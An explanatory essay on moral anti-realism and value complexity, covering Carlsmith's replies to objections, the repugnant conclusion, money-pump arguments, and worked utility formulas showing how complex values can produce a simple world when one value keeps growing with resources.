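Carlsmith considers several objections to this policy. A slaveholder could have defended himself in the same way, but an anti-realist who raises this objection has to explain in what sense the slaveholder's values were wrong. The policy also has no short description, but it isn't clear why anyone should mind. Finally, it gives no guidance in cases where a person has no intuition. Carlsmith thinks this last objection has some merit, though the person can often wait until such a case arises.

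Keeping a theory simple can also mean accepting an unattractive conclusion. Carlsmith describes an argument that starts from principles most people find attractive. Imagine 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding 990 billion people whose lives are just worth living, at 1, seems like an improvement. Giving all 1,000 billion people a welfare of 3 seems better still, since the total and average would be higher and everyone would be equal. If "better than" carries over from one step to the next, a population of 1,000 billion at 3 is better than one of 10 billion at 100.

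Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he would rather keep a world of 5 billion very happy people than accept it, even if he couldn't say which principle was wrong. A moral realist might reply that the truth can be unpleasant, but an anti-realist needs some other reason to give up the happier world.

Carlsmith thinks a liking for order gives the anti-realist too weak a reason to make her values orderly. She cares about other things as well, and it is hard to see why that liking should outweigh the difference between a wonderful world and a barely tolerable one. But nobody can act on an outright contradiction. Anna can't both buy the coat and not buy it, however little she cares about consistency.

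Other philosophers warn that incoherent preferences can cost money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. If she has an apple, she'll pay a penny to swap it for a pear, another to swap the pear for an orange, and a third to get her apple back. Carlsmith replies that people seldom meet such a series of offers, and that someone who sees it coming can choose one fruit and stick to it. To make her preferences coherent, she would also have to give up at least one of them. If they concern whole populations instead of fruit, she may mind giving one up much more than losing a few pence.

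Even if the warning about money were decisive, it wouldn't favour simple values. A person could rank every possible outcome without going in a circle and still need a thousand pages to write the ranking down. Carlsmith thinks ethics is worth doing without moral realism, but he sees it as a way of deciding what to do, rather than a search for the hidden pattern in our intuitions. On that view, Ruth may decide to live by one principle, but she can't claim its simplicity makes it more likely to be correct than Anna's long list.

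### Why complex values can lead to a simple world

The complexity of a person's values also doesn't tell us how complex the world would be if she could arrange it as she liked. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes a hypothetical alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel intense pleasure. As long as this is impossible, he behaves much like a human. If he gained enough power, he would fill the universe with copies of the same thing, although his values are at least as complex as ours.

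Simple values can lead to complicated results. A museum director whose only goal was to make every exhibit different would end up with an extremely varied museum.

People may resemble the alien more than it seems, because some of their values are easier to satisfy than others. A person has time for only so many close friends, but someone who wants there to be as many happy people as possible could always use more resources, such as another planet for people to live on.

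Let r be the resources a person controls, and suppose that her utility, a number for how well things go by her own values, is

U = 100r/(r + 1) + 0.001r.

The term 100r/(r + 1) stands for all the values that level off, such as friendship, comfort and a good reputation, and it never reaches 100. The term 0.001r stands for a value that keeps growing, such as the number of happy people. At r = 1, the values that level off contribute 50 and the growing one contributes 0.001, so we would hardly notice that she had it. At r = 1,000,000, the values that level off contribute about 100 and the growing one contributes 1,000.

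In this formula, the same resources serve both purposes. If she has to divide them, she can spend s on the values that level off and the rest on the growing one:

U = 100s/(s + 1) + 0.001(r − s).

If she has already spent s units on the values that level off, an extra unit spent on them adds about 100/(s + 1)², while an extra unit spent on happy people always adds 0.001. These are equal when s is about 315, so with a million units she does best to spend 99.97 per cent of them on happy people, for a utility of about 1,099. If she ignored her other values and spent every unit on happy people, she would still get 1,000.

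*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* concludes that if only a few human values keep growing with resources, an AI that pursued just those might achieve almost everything we want. It adds that this works only if the values add up. Suppose that they multiply instead:

U = [100s/(s + 1)] × 0.001(r − s).

If she spends nothing on the values that level off, the part in square brackets is 0, and so is her utility, no matter how many happy people there are. With a million units, her best choice of s is now about 999, which gives a utility of about 99,800. She still spends 99.9 per cent of her resources on happy people, but she can no longer ignore her other values.

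Values could also be multiplied together within each life. If pleasure counted for nothing in a life without friendship, freedom or variety, she would have to provide all of these for everyone she created, and her world would be complicated almost everywhere.

The researcher Carl Shulman points out that if the future's value is a product of many factors, people who try to improve it gain little from fixing one factor, because they are likely to get many others wrong. If ten factors are each at half their best level, the product is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent of the maximum, and perfecting one of them raises it only to 0.2 per cent. If the ten factors were instead added with equal weight, the future would start at 50 per cent of the maximum, and perfecting one would raise it to 55 per cent.

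We don't know which formula comes closer to most people's values. People sometimes say money is worthless without friends, which suggests multiplication, but most of them would also think it good to cure a lonely man's toothache. Since nobody has controlled a million times the resources of an ordinary life, people can only guess which of their wants would level off.
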